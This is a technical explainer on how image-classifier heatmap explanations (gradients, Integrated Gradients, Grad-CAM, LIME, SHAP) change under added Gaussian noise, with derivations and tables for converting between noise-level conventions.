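# Testing image heatmap explanations with Gaussian noise: how they degrade and how to choose the noise level

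## What the noise test is and which heatmaps it is applied to

A noise test measures how much a heatmap explanation changes when someone adds a little random noise to the image. The heatmap explains the output of an image classifier, a model (nearly always a neural network) that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "gazelle" or "trailer truck". The heatmap is an array of importance scores, one per pixel or region, which most software draws as colours over the picture. Researchers also call it a saliency map, sensitivity map or attribution map. An explainer is the procedure that produces a heatmap from a model and an image, and dozens exist.

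As Sarpong and Commey point out in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), there is no ground-truth attribution to measure a heatmap against. Researchers instead check for properties that a good heatmap should have. One of the easier ones to check is that the heatmap changes little when harmless noise is added to the image.

### Class scores and what a heatmap shows

A classifier computes one number for each class it can recognise. This number is the class score, or logit, and the label is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the scores S into positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as probabilities:

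P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σₖ exp(S(k))

A heatmap explains the score of one class, the target class, which is usually the class the model predicts. Whoever makes the heatmap has to choose between the score before softmax and the probability after it, and the two can behave differently. Suppose a model gives "cat" a score of 5, "dog" 3 and "fox" 1. Softmax turns the cat score into a probability of 0.87. If the dog score falls to 1, the cat probability rises to 0.96, although the cat score has not changed.

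Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated images to maximise a class's unnormalised score rather than its probability, because an optimiser can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, also use the score before softmax. The choice matters for a noise test because the derivative of a probability contains the derivatives of all the other classes' scores. If the heatmap for "cat" is computed from the probability, noise that disturbs only the "dog" score can change it.

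The word "importance" is also ambiguous. It can mean sensitivity (how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly) or contribution (how much of the score is due to that pixel). Sarpong and Commey show that the two can differ greatly, using the function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1. Setting x to zero reduces the output from about 0.993 to zero, so x contributes the whole output. Yet the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so the output is hardly sensitive to small changes in x. Some explainers measure sensitivity and others measure contribution, so two heatmaps of the same prediction can disagree without either being wrong.

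### Gradient-based explainers

Gradient-based explainers pass derivatives of the class score, or modified versions of them, back through the network to the pixels. The plain gradient heatmap of Simonyan and colleagues is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value, and takes a single backward pass to compute. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel.

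Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. In a linear model, this product is the pixel's exact contribution to the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with value 0 always gets an importance of 0, so if 0 encodes black, the heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often an all-black one, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. The resulting scores add up to the difference in class score between the image and the baseline. In the one-variable example above, the method gives the full 0.993.

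Two further explainers alter the backward pass. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the signal travels back through the network's ReLUs (units that output zero for any negative input), so mainly positive evidence reaches the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and redistributes it backwards one layer at a time. It splits each unit's share among the units that fed into it, keeping the total the same from layer to layer.

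SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of the image, computes a gradient heatmap for each and averages them.

Class activation maps (CAMs) trace a class score back to a late layer of a convolutional network, not all the way to the pixels. That layer produces feature maps, small grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), averages the derivative of the class score over each feature map to get a weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. In the VGG network the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. The original CAM worked only for networks with a particular final stage, a restriction that Grad-CAM removed. A variant called Grad-CAM++ gives more weight to positive derivatives. Another, Score-CAM, uses no gradients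 and instead masks the image with each feature map and records the resulting class score.

### Perturbation-based explainers

Perturbation-based explainers hide or change parts of the image and record how the class score changes, so they need no access to the model's internals. The simplest is occlusion, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). It covers one part of the image at a time with a patch and treats the parts that lower the score most when covered as the most important. RISE applies many random masks and scores each pixel by the average class score over the masks that leave it visible.

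For images, LIME usually divides the picture into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and hides random subsets of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which superpixels are visible. The model's coefficients form the heatmap. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A region's importance is the average change in the score when it is revealed, taken over every order in which the regions could be revealed. With 20 regions, an exact calculation needs the scores of about a million subsets, so SHAP usually works from a sample.

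An explainer that draws random masks can return two different heatmaps for the same image, and this rerun variation complicates the noise test. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) compares three runs on identical inputs. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP gave the same top features every time, whereas none of the perturbation-based explainers had an average overlap above one half. Those inputs came from security software, not photographs, so the figure does not apply directly to images. The amount of variation also depends on how many samples the explainer takes. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each input from four tabular datasets, and on two of them SHAP's scores were practically identical from run to run.

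### The test step by step

Additive Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel value. These numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation sigma, so about two thirds of them lie within one sigma of zero. The noise level is sigma divided by the width of the input's value range. For an image with values from 0 to 255, a noise level of 0.025 means a sigma of about 6.4.

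The test then runs as follows.

1. Choose the target class, normally the class that the model predicts for the clean image, and compute the heatmap of the clean image.
2. Draw Gaussian noise at the chosen level and add it to the image.
3. Run the classifier on the noisy image. Check that it still predicts the same class, and record how far the class scores have moved.
4. Compute the heatmap of the noisy image, with the same target class and the same explainer settings.
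5. Compare the two heatmaps with a similarity score, for example the Pearson correlation (PCC), which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern.
6. Repeat with fresh draws of noise, on many images and at several noise levels.
7. Plot the average similarity against the noise level. The result is the degradation curve.

If the explainer samples at random, it also needs to be run twice on the clean image. The similarity between those two heatmaps is the most that can be expected from the noisy comparison. If the noisy comparison gives the same similarity, a value below 1 is not evidence that the noise had an effect.

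In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues ran roughly this test on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. To keep the network's output approximately unchanged, they used noise levels from 0.005 to 0.025, where accuracy fell only mildly. At 0.025, the average correlation between clean and noisy heatmaps for the same network was 0.32 with the plain gradient and 0.91 with LRP.

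### Why similar images should get similar heatmaps

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) give the reasoning behind the test in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They argue that an explanation that is valid around an image should stay roughly constant for images close to it. People may also want to use an explanation to predict what the model will do with slightly different inputs, which requires the explanation to hold for those inputs too. They made three noisy versions of a handwritten digit by adding Gaussian noise. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the heatmaps changed considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically. Because this example uses a single digit, it illustrates the problem but does not measure its extent.

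Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a heatmap of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. If the heatmap of a visually identical image with the same diagnosis highlights different tissue, the doctor has little reason to rely on either heatmap.

The expectation holds only as far as the model treats the two images alike, which is why the test includes step 3. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) counts an explanation as sensitive in this sense only if the model is robust to the change and the explanation is not. Agarwal and colleagues go further in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), arguing that an explanation *should* differ between two images if the model's behaviour differs, and they count the model's internal representations as relevant information about that behaviour. On this view, an unchanged label is a rather weak check, since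 a network could reach the same label through different internal representations.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether a heatmap should be stable when the model is not, for example because the model gives weight to background noise. They answer that it depends on what the heatmap is for. Someone debugging the model probably wants to see the noisy pixels in the heatmap, while someone trying to understand the subject of the picture wants to see only the aspects that the model uses consistently.

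A stable heatmap can still be wrong. An explainer that returned the same heatmap for every image would get a perfect score on any noise test but explain nothing. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) make this point formally, noting that the explanation with the lowest possible sensitivity is a "vacuous constant explanation". Real explainers can have a milder form of this problem. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues show a picture of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation gives nearly the same heatmap for either target class.

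An explainer's heatmap can be unstable without being wrong. A gradient heatmap shows the model's sensitivity at one exact input, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that it can be right about both the clean image and the altered one. The gradient itself has changed, often because the class score curves sharply between the two.

### Smoothing noise and deliberate attacks

Gaussian noise also turns up inside some explainers, and it is easy to mix up the two uses. Test noise goes into an image so that someone can see whether the heatmap changes. Smoothing noise is part of the explainer. If M(x) is the gradient heatmap of image x, SmoothGrad returns

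(1/n) × [M(x + e₁) + M(x + e₂) + … + M(x + eₙ)]

where every e is a fresh draw of noise over the whole image. Smilkov and colleagues introduced this averaging to make heatmaps look less grainy, not to test them.

Test noise and smoothing noise are both measured as a share of the value range, but smoothing noise is usually much larger. Smoothing noise is 5–20% of the range in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for instance, while test noise is 0.5–2.5% in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A test of SmoothGrad uses both kinds. It adds test noise to each image, then makes n copies of the result and adds smoothing noise to each copy. With 100 images, 10 draws, 5 noise levels and n = 50, the noisy images alone require 250,000 gradient computations.

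Random noise also differs from a change designed to mislead. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for such changes in up to 300 small steps, each chosen to move the heatmap further from the original while the predicted label stayed the same. For comparison, they shifted every pixel up or down at random by a fixed amount. On 512 ImageNet photographs, random shifts of size 8 left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in common with the original heatmap, and the designed changes altered the heatmaps considerably more.

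A search of this kind finds a worst case, which reveals little about the effect of ordinary noise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the alteration that changed the heatmap most relative to the alteration's size. They found an altered photograph of a bull mastiff to which the model gave almost the same probability as the original (0.7307 against 0.7308), although the gradient heatmap was strikingly different. Yeh and colleagues use max-sensitivity, a measure that falls between a worst-case search and a test with ordinary noise. It is the largest change in the heatmap within a given distance of the image, which they estimate from random samples. A paper's terminology doesn't reliably show which kind of change it used. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues call their noisy images "adversarially perturbed", although the noise is purely random.

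## Why a little noise can change a heatmap a lot

A plain gradient heatmap consists of the slopes of the class score at one image. Noise moves the image slightly, and the heatmap changes if the slopes are different at the new position. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a linear model's gradient heatmap does not depend on the image, because the slopes are the same everywhere. A neural network is not linear, and its slopes can change a lot when the change to the image is too small to see, even where the score barely changes.

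### Smooth scores: the change depends on curvature

Let the function g(x) denote the target class score of an image x, where x is a list of n pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. The gradient ∇g(x) is the list of the n first derivatives of g, and the Hessian H is the n × n matrix of its second derivatives. The entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the derivative for pixel value i changes as pixel value j changes. In a linear model, every entry of H is zero.

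Now add Gaussian noise e with standard deviation σ (sigma). If the noise is small enough for H to stay roughly constant between x and x + e, then

∇g(x + e) − ∇g(x) ≈ He

The expected size of this change follows in three steps.

1. Entry i of He is Hᵢ₁e₁ + Hᵢ₂e₂ + … + Hᵢₙeₙ.
2. The noise values are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The sum therefore has mean zero and variance σ²(Hᵢ₁² + Hᵢ₂² + … + Hᵢₙ²).
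3. The squared length of He is the sum of its squared entries, so its expected value is the sum of the n variances:

E‖He‖² = σ² Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ² = σ²‖H‖²

The change in the gradient typically has length about σ‖H‖, where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of H, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Doubling the noise therefore doubles the change.

Dombrowski and colleagues use the same identity in reverse, to estimate ‖H‖. An exact calculation would take one backward pass per pixel value, so they instead draw a random vector and compute its product with H in two backward passes. A single random vector gave an error of about 6%, so this is a practical way to measure the curvature of a smooth network.

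Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) extended the expansion to higher orders in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*. They found that the variance of the gradient across noisy copies depends only on the second and higher derivatives of the score, so a large gradient is not a sign that the heatmap will be unstable. The first term of their series is the variance in step 2.

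### How the score can stay put while the gradient turns

The noise e changes the score by approximately ∇g · e, plus a smaller term from the curvature. Only the part of the noise along the gradient contributes to ∇g · e, which has standard deviation σ‖∇g‖. The change in the gradient depends on the Hessian H instead. If ‖∇g‖ is small and ‖H‖ is large, the score hardly changes but the gradient can change direction a lot.

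An example with two pixel values shows how a little noise can change a heatmap much more than the score. Let g(x, y) = x + 100xy. At (0, 0) the score is 0 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the heatmap highlights only the first pixel. Suppose noise moves the image to (0.01, 0). The score rises to just 0.01, but the gradient becomes (1, 1), so the heatmap now gives both pixels the same importance. A score change of 0.01 would not change the label in a classifier whose top two class scores are 5 and 3.

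Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) make the same distinction in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. A gradient can be large but stable, so noise changes the score but not the heatmap. Protecting a network's predicted label against small changes to the image therefore does not guarantee a stable gradient, though it may help.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction in which a small change to the image alters the gradient most with the direction that alters the score most. The two directions are the same in a model with one unit, but the researchers show that they generally differ in a two-layer network. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they describe the two directions as orthogonal (at right angles). The one-unit model is also misleading because its gradient always lies along the unit's weights, so noise can rescale the heatmap but not rearrange it. The pattern can change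 only if the network combines several units with different weights.

### From the size of the change to a similarity score

Most similarity scores ignore the overall scale of a heatmap and compare its pattern. The simplest to work out is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Let r be the length of the change divided by the length of the clean gradient. If the change is perpendicular to the clean gradient, the clean gradient and the change form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the noisy gradient is the long side. Therefore

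cosine similarity = 1 / √(1 + r²)

| r | Angle between the gradients | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.45 |

Assuming a perpendicular change is a reasonable starting point because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The assumption is approximate because the change tends to follow the directions in which the score curves most. Measured similarity scores will also differ from these figures because most heatmaps use absolute values and the Pearson correlation subtracts the mean.

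From the derivation above, r is typically σ‖H‖ / ‖∇g‖. With a gradient of length 2, a Hessian norm of 200 and a σ of 0.01, r is 1 and the similarity falls to about 0.71, while the ∇g · e part of the score change is typically only 0.02. A Hessian norm of 200 is not extreme, since Dombrowski and colleagues measured an average of about 500 in one CIFAR-10 network with smooth units.

The formula also shows that a small gradient makes a heatmap less stable. The gradient can be small when the score has levelled off, so that small changes to the image barely affect it. Noise can then easily outweigh the few slopes that remain.

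### ReLU networks: the gradient jumps

The derivation fails for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink at 0, where it does not exist. Lee and colleagues explain that as long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of the image. The images that share one on-off pattern form a linear region with flat sides, and the gradient is constant throughout it. H is therefore zero inside the region, so the formula σ‖H‖ gives no change at any noise level.

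The gradient of a ReLU network jumps when noise carries the image across a boundary into a region with different slopes. Anyone who needs the network's Hessian has to work around this. For example, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth approximation, when they searched for changes to the image that would alter the heatmap.

The chance of a jump depends on how close the image is to the boundary. Let z be the input to a ReLU, which switches when z passes zero. Lee and colleagues show that the distance from the image to the boundary is |z| / ‖∇z‖, where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the pixels. If z = −0.06 and ‖∇z‖ = 3, the distance is 0.02.

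Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ along any one direction, however many pixels the image has. It therefore pushes the image across a flat boundary at distance 0.02 with probability 1 − Φ(0.02/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Sigma | Distance to the boundary, in sigmas | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 34% |

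Less noise makes the change in the gradient smaller if the score is smooth, but if there is a single boundary, the change becomes rarer and stays the same size. At a sigma of 0.01, about 98 out of 100 noisy copies would have exactly the same gradient as the clean image. A test with one draw of noise per image could easily miss the change, which is a good reason to use several.

The score can be the same on both sides of a jump, or rather of two. Dombrowski and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two ReLUs:

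g(x) = relu(w₁ · x) + relu(w₂ · x), with w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (1, −1)/√2

At the point (0, −0.01), only the unit with weights w₂ is on, so the gradient is w₂. At (0, 0.01), only the unit with weights w₁ is on, so the gradient is w₁. The score is about 0.007 at both points, but the two gradients are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. It is even possible to move from the first point to the second without changing the score. The unit with weights w₁ switches on partway, and the unit with weights w₂ switches off later.

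### Many boundaries in a real network

A real classifier has a boundary for each of its many units. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary in small, fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Throughout training, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For a network with three layers of 64 units, that is 0.002 to 0.008. They also found that the number of regions along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of units.

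The CIFAR-10 network in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments has nearly 100,000 units. If the same rule held there, the nearest boundary would be around 0.00001 away, and even very faint noise would cross many boundaries on every draw. This figure is only a rough guide, because Hanin and Rolnick did not test convolutional networks of this size. Each jump is likely to be small, though, because one unit among so many contributes little to the gradient.

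When many small jumps add up, a ReLU network's gradient can seem to change smoothly, but its degradation curve should still fall faster at first than a smooth network's. In a smooth network, the squared length of the gradient's change grows with σ² at low noise. In a ReLU network, the expected number of crossings grows roughly with σ. If the jumps point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up, so the squared length of the total change also grows roughly with σ, which is faster than σ² when σ is small. Similarity can therefore fall noticeably at noise levels that would barely affect a smooth network.

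*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) traces noise through a convolutional network layer by layer. A convolution computes a weighted sum of neighbouring values, so Gaussian noise stays Gaussian, and its standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A filter that averages nine pixels reduces the standard deviation to a third, while a filter that responds to sharp differences can increase it.

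When the noise reaches the ReLUs, a unit that is off for the clean image can switch on in some noisy copies. The backward pass then runs through a part of the network it skipped for the clean image. If the unit's clean input is z = −0.02 and the noise there has standard deviation 0.02, the unit switches on in 16% of copies.

Max pooling adds another kind of switch. It keeps only the largest value in each small window, and the backward pass sends the whole gradient to the position of that value. If noise makes a neighbouring value the largest, the gradient moves to the neighbour's position, so the heatmap's highlights change in position as well as in strength.

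Essafouri and colleagues observed such shifts in a weather forecasting model. They computed gradient maps for rainfall around Paris in 100 weather events, adding noise to one input variable. The peak of the map moved by up to about 32 km for a one-step forecast and 115 km for a five-step forecast, although the output hardly changed, with a relative prediction error below 1.5%. These results may not carry over directly to image classifiers, because the model forecasts weather and the five-step forecast runs the same network five times in a row.

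Essafouri and colleagues' argument for transformers is more tentative. An attention layer computes weights that determine how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. These weights are also a factor in the gradient, so noise that changes them changes the heatmap. To show that this change can be large, they rely partly on a result that attention has no global limit on its sensitivity. But that result applies to inputs that can be arbitrarily large, and pixel values are bounded. Only measurement can show how often ordinary noise has a large effect on attention in a trained classifier.

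### One pixel's derivatives under invisible noise

Smilkov and colleagues show the effect in a real image classifier. They added a single sample of Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.01 to one image, scaling the noise gradually from zero to full strength. The last image looked the same as the first to a human, and the model classified every image along the way correctly.

At each stage, Smilkov and colleagues recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. All three changed considerably. The researchers plotted them as fractions of the largest entry in the whole gradient, to check that they weren't just seeing a negligible pixel fluctuate around zero. The fluctuations were large even on this scale, so the pixel's importance relative to the rest of the image did change.

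*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* suggests that much of the graininess in gradient heatmaps comes from "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". It also mentions that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision. The paper's demonstration doesn't settle which explanation is right, because an unstable gradient can still be correct. It also covers only one pixel, one image and one draw of noise, so it can't show how common such fluctuations are.

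### What the worst-case bound leaves out

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far a gradient heatmap can change. Consider any path from the image x to the altered image x′. A short step along the path changes the gradient by at most the length of the step times the Hessian norm at that point. Adding up the steps gives

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x′)‖ ≤ H* × L

where H* is the largest Frobenius norm that the Hessian reaches anywhere and L is the length of the path. For a straight path, L is simply the length of the noise, ‖e‖.

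For ReLU networks H* is infinite or undefined, so they prove a separate bound for paths along which the score stays constant. The squared change is at most the number of kinks on the path times the product of all the layers' squared weight norms. Given these two bounds, training that lowers the curvature or the weights should make heatmaps more stable.

The bounds are much less useful for predicting the effect of random noise. The length of Gaussian noise over n pixel values is close to σ√n, so the smooth bound is about H*σ√n, while the derivation above gives a typical change of only σ‖H‖. Even if the Hessian were the same everywhere, the bound would be √n times too high, which is a factor of 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. This is because the bound has to cover a change that lies entirely along the direction of greatest curvature, whereas random noise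 spreads over all n directions and very little of its length lies along that one.

Ghorbani and colleagues' one-unit model shows the same gap. When every pixel shifts by the same amount, the effects on the gradient all add up if the signs of the shifts are chosen to match the weights, but mostly cancel if the signs are random. If the weights are equal in size, the matched change has about √n times the effect of a typical random one, where n is the number of pixels. This helps explain why designed changes disturb heatmaps so much more than noise does.

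H* is also a maximum over all possible images, so one sharply curved spot far from any real photograph can raise it. The bound limits the length of the gradient's change, but not relative to the length of the gradient itself, so it can't be converted into a similarity score. A small bound guarantees that the gradient is stable, even against deliberate attacks, but a large one is no evidence that noise will disturb the heatmap. Measuring a few noisy copies would be more informative.

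### Why path averages and coarse maps should change less

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the image. Suppose that in a ReLU network this path crosses a boundary where the gradient jumps, 60% of the way along, and that noise moves the crossing to 60.1%. The gradient is now different on only 0.1% of the path, so the average changes by a thousandth of the jump. A plain gradient taken at an image close to the boundary would change by the whole jump if the noise moved the image across, and otherwise would not change at all.

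The noise is also weaker along most of the path. A point halfway between the baseline and the image receives only half of the noise, and the baseline receives none. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive bounds for a smooth one-unit model with weights w. Let a be the largest slope of the unit's activation function, b its largest curvature and u the baseline. The change in the heatmap is then at most

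- b‖w‖² × ‖e‖ for the plain gradient
- (a‖w‖ + ½b‖w‖²‖x − u‖) × ‖e‖ for Integrated Gradients

Only Integrated Gradients includes a multiplication by x − u, so it is fairer to compare its bound with that of a plain gradient multiplied by the same difference. By the same reasoning, the bound for that product has the full curvature term, while the bound for Integrated Gradients has half of it. The term a‖w‖ comes from the multiplication by noisy pixel values and remains even if the curvature is zero. Path averaging should therefore reduce the effect of noise but cannot remove it. Noise can also add or remove whole boundary crossings, which the one-unit model leaves out.

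Ghorbani and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Of the explainers they attacked, Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disturb, although they still succeeded in disturbing it. Some of its stability may come from multiplying the gradients by the image, not from averaging them. The clean and noisy images are nearly identical, so multiplying by them gives the two heatmaps a shared pattern.

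Coarse late-layer maps such as Grad-CAM's should change less. Grad-CAM stops its backward pass at a late layer, so ReLUs switching on or off in earlier layers do not directly affect its derivatives. These switches do affect the feature maps, but a ReLU network's values change continuously even where its gradient jumps, so a small amount of noise cannot make a feature map jump.

Grad-CAM averages the derivatives it uses over each feature map. On a 14 × 14 grid, averaging would shrink 196 independent fluctuations by a factor of 14. Real fluctuations are partly correlated, so the reduction is probably smaller. If the chosen layer is followed only by an average over each feature map and one linear layer, the derivatives of the class score are constant, so noise can change the heatmap only by changing the feature maps.

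Coarse heatmaps are also stable partly because they lack the detail to show small changes. On a 224 × 224 image, each cell of a 14 × 14 grid covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. If the important evidence moves by a few pixels within one square, a pixel-level heatmap can look quite different while the coarse map stays almost the same.

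## How to state the amount of noise

"Noise of 0.1" could mean noise strong enough to hide most of a picture's detail or too weak to change a single pixel of an 8-bit image. It depends on whether 0.1 is a standard deviation, a variance or the total length of the noise vector, and on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 255 or over some other range. The table converts each reading into a standard deviation as a fraction of the value range. For Gaussian noise, this fraction is the noise level.

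| Meaning of "0.1" | Standard deviation / range |
|---|---|
| Variance, values 0 to 1 | 0.32 |
| Scale parameter of Laplace noise, values 0 to 1 | 0.14 |
| Sigma, values 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, values 0 to 1 | 0.058 |
| Sigma after ImageNet normalisation | about 0.022 |
| Total length, CIFAR-10 image, values 0 to 1 | 0.0018 |
| Sigma, values 0 to 255 | 0.0004 |
| Total length, 224 × 224 colour image, values 0 to 1 | 0.00026 |

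The largest of these is more than a thousand times the smallest.

### Sigma, variance and the value range

Dividing a sigma on the 0 to 255 scale by 255 converts it to the 0 to 1 scale. If a paper gives a variance instead, its square root is the sigma. *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, 2025) labels variances of 0.0005, 0.006 and 0.01 as low, medium and high, which correspond to sigmas of about 0.022, 0.077 and 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale. The medium noise is therefore closer to the high noise when measured by sigma (77% of it) than by variance (60%).

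Most classifiers take normalised values, which are on neither scale. Preprocessing subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. Models trained on the ImageNet photographs commonly divide by 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. If someone adds noise after this step, its sigma on the 0 to 1 scale is the stated sigma multiplied by that channel's standard deviation. A stated sigma of 0.1 becomes 0.0229 for red, 0.0224 for green and 0.0225 for blue.

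Stating sigma as a fraction of the range avoids most of this trouble, because rescaling the pixel values changes sigma and the range by the same factor. A small error remains if the range covers all three normalised channels together. They run from −2.12 (black in the red channel) to 2.64 (white in the blue channel), a width of 4.76. Each channel alone is only about 4.4 wide, so a nominal noise level of 0.025 is about 0.027 of a single channel's range.

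The range can also be ambiguous. Dombrowski and colleagues use the minimum and maximum of the input domain, which are the same for every image. Some code uses the smallest and largest values in each image. At a noise level of 0.025, a hazy photograph with values from 0.3 to 0.7 then gets a sigma of 0.01, while a photograph with values from 0 to 1 gets 0.025. A range taken from a whole dataset is the same for every image, but one unusually bright pixel can set it, and adding images can change it.

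### The same number for different kinds of noise

Uniform noise between −a and a has a standard deviation of a/√3. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses 0.02 in two of its measures, as the standard deviation of Gaussian noise in one and as the limit a of uniform noise in the other. The uniform noise therefore has a standard deviation of only 0.0115.

Dombrowski and colleagues also test Laplace noise, which produces large values more often than Gaussian noise does. They set its scale parameter, not its standard deviation, to the noise level times the range. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, so at the same nominal level their Laplace noise has a standard deviation 41% larger than their Gaussian noise.

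A parameter called epsilon needs even more care because it may not equal the standard deviation of the noise. Perceptron, a toolkit for testing classifiers, generates Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to epsilon/√3, then multiplies the noise by epsilon again before adding it to the image. For pixel values from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.1 gives a final standard deviation of about 0.006.

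### Decibels

Image-processing papers often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when there is less noise:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(range / root-mean-square error)

For Gaussian noise without clipping, the root-mean-square error is sigma. The PSNR is then −20 log₁₀(noise level), and the noise level is 10 to the power −PSNR/20. Halving sigma raises the PSNR by about 6 dB.

PSNR differs from the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the noise with the image's own values rather than with the maximum possible pixel value. If a dark image has a root-mean-square value of 0.1 and sigma is 0.025, the signal-to-noise ratio is 12 dB but the PSNR is 32 dB.

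PSNR also doesn't identify the kind of noise. In their salt-and-pepper test, Dombrowski and colleagues turned three random pixels of a CIFAR-10 image black or white. If those pixels were originally mid-grey, the PSNR would be about 31 dB, close to that of Gaussian noise at a level of 0.025, which changes every pixel slightly.

The next table converts between the common units for Gaussian noise. Every row describes Gaussian noise except the third, which describes uniform noise between −0.02 and 0.02. The normalised column uses an average divisor of 0.225, and the variances and lengths assume values from 0 to 1.

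| Noise level | Sigma, 0 to 255 | Sigma, normalised | Variance | PSNR (dB) | Length, CIFAR-10 | Length, 224 × 224 colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.022 | 0.000025 | 46 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.044 | 0.0001 | 40 | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| 0.0115 | 2.9 | 0.051 | 0.00013 | 39 | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| 0.022 | 5.7 | 0.099 | 0.0005 | 33 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| 0.025 | 6.4 | 0.11 | 0.000625 | 32 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
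| 0.077 | 20 | 0.34 | 0.006 | 22 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 20 | 5.5 | 39 |

### Total length and image size

The length of the noise is close to σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image, so it depends on the image's size as well as on σ. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so at the same σ the noise is seven times as long.

Noise of a fixed length is therefore much fainter on a larger image. A length of 1.4 corresponds to a sigma of 0.025 on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.0036 on the larger one, which is less than one intensity step of an 8-bit image.

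Using the same σ does not make two image sizes fully comparable either. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels receives equally strong noise at both sizes. But if a network relies on the average brightness of a quarter of the picture, the noise in that average is σ/16 for a CIFAR-10 image, where the quarter has 256 pixels, and σ/112 for the larger image, where it has 12,544. A similarity score measured on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.025 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the same noise on a large photograph.

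Some measures divide the change in the heatmap by the length of the noise, so the score depends on image size. Martino and Tschiatschek's version of max-sensitivity does this after scaling each heatmap to length 1. For Integrated Gradients, the median score was 0.038 on the network Inception-v3 and between 0.068 and 0.092 on five other networks. Inception-v3 normally takes 299 × 299 images and the others take 224 × 224. The noise has a length of about 6.0 on the larger images and 4.5 on the smaller ones, so the same change in the heatmap would score 25% lower on Inception-v3. Multiplying the medians by these lengths gives changes of about 0.23 for Inception-v3 and 0.30 to 0.41 for the others. Inception-v3 still has the most stable heatmaps, but by a smaller margin.

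### Clipping

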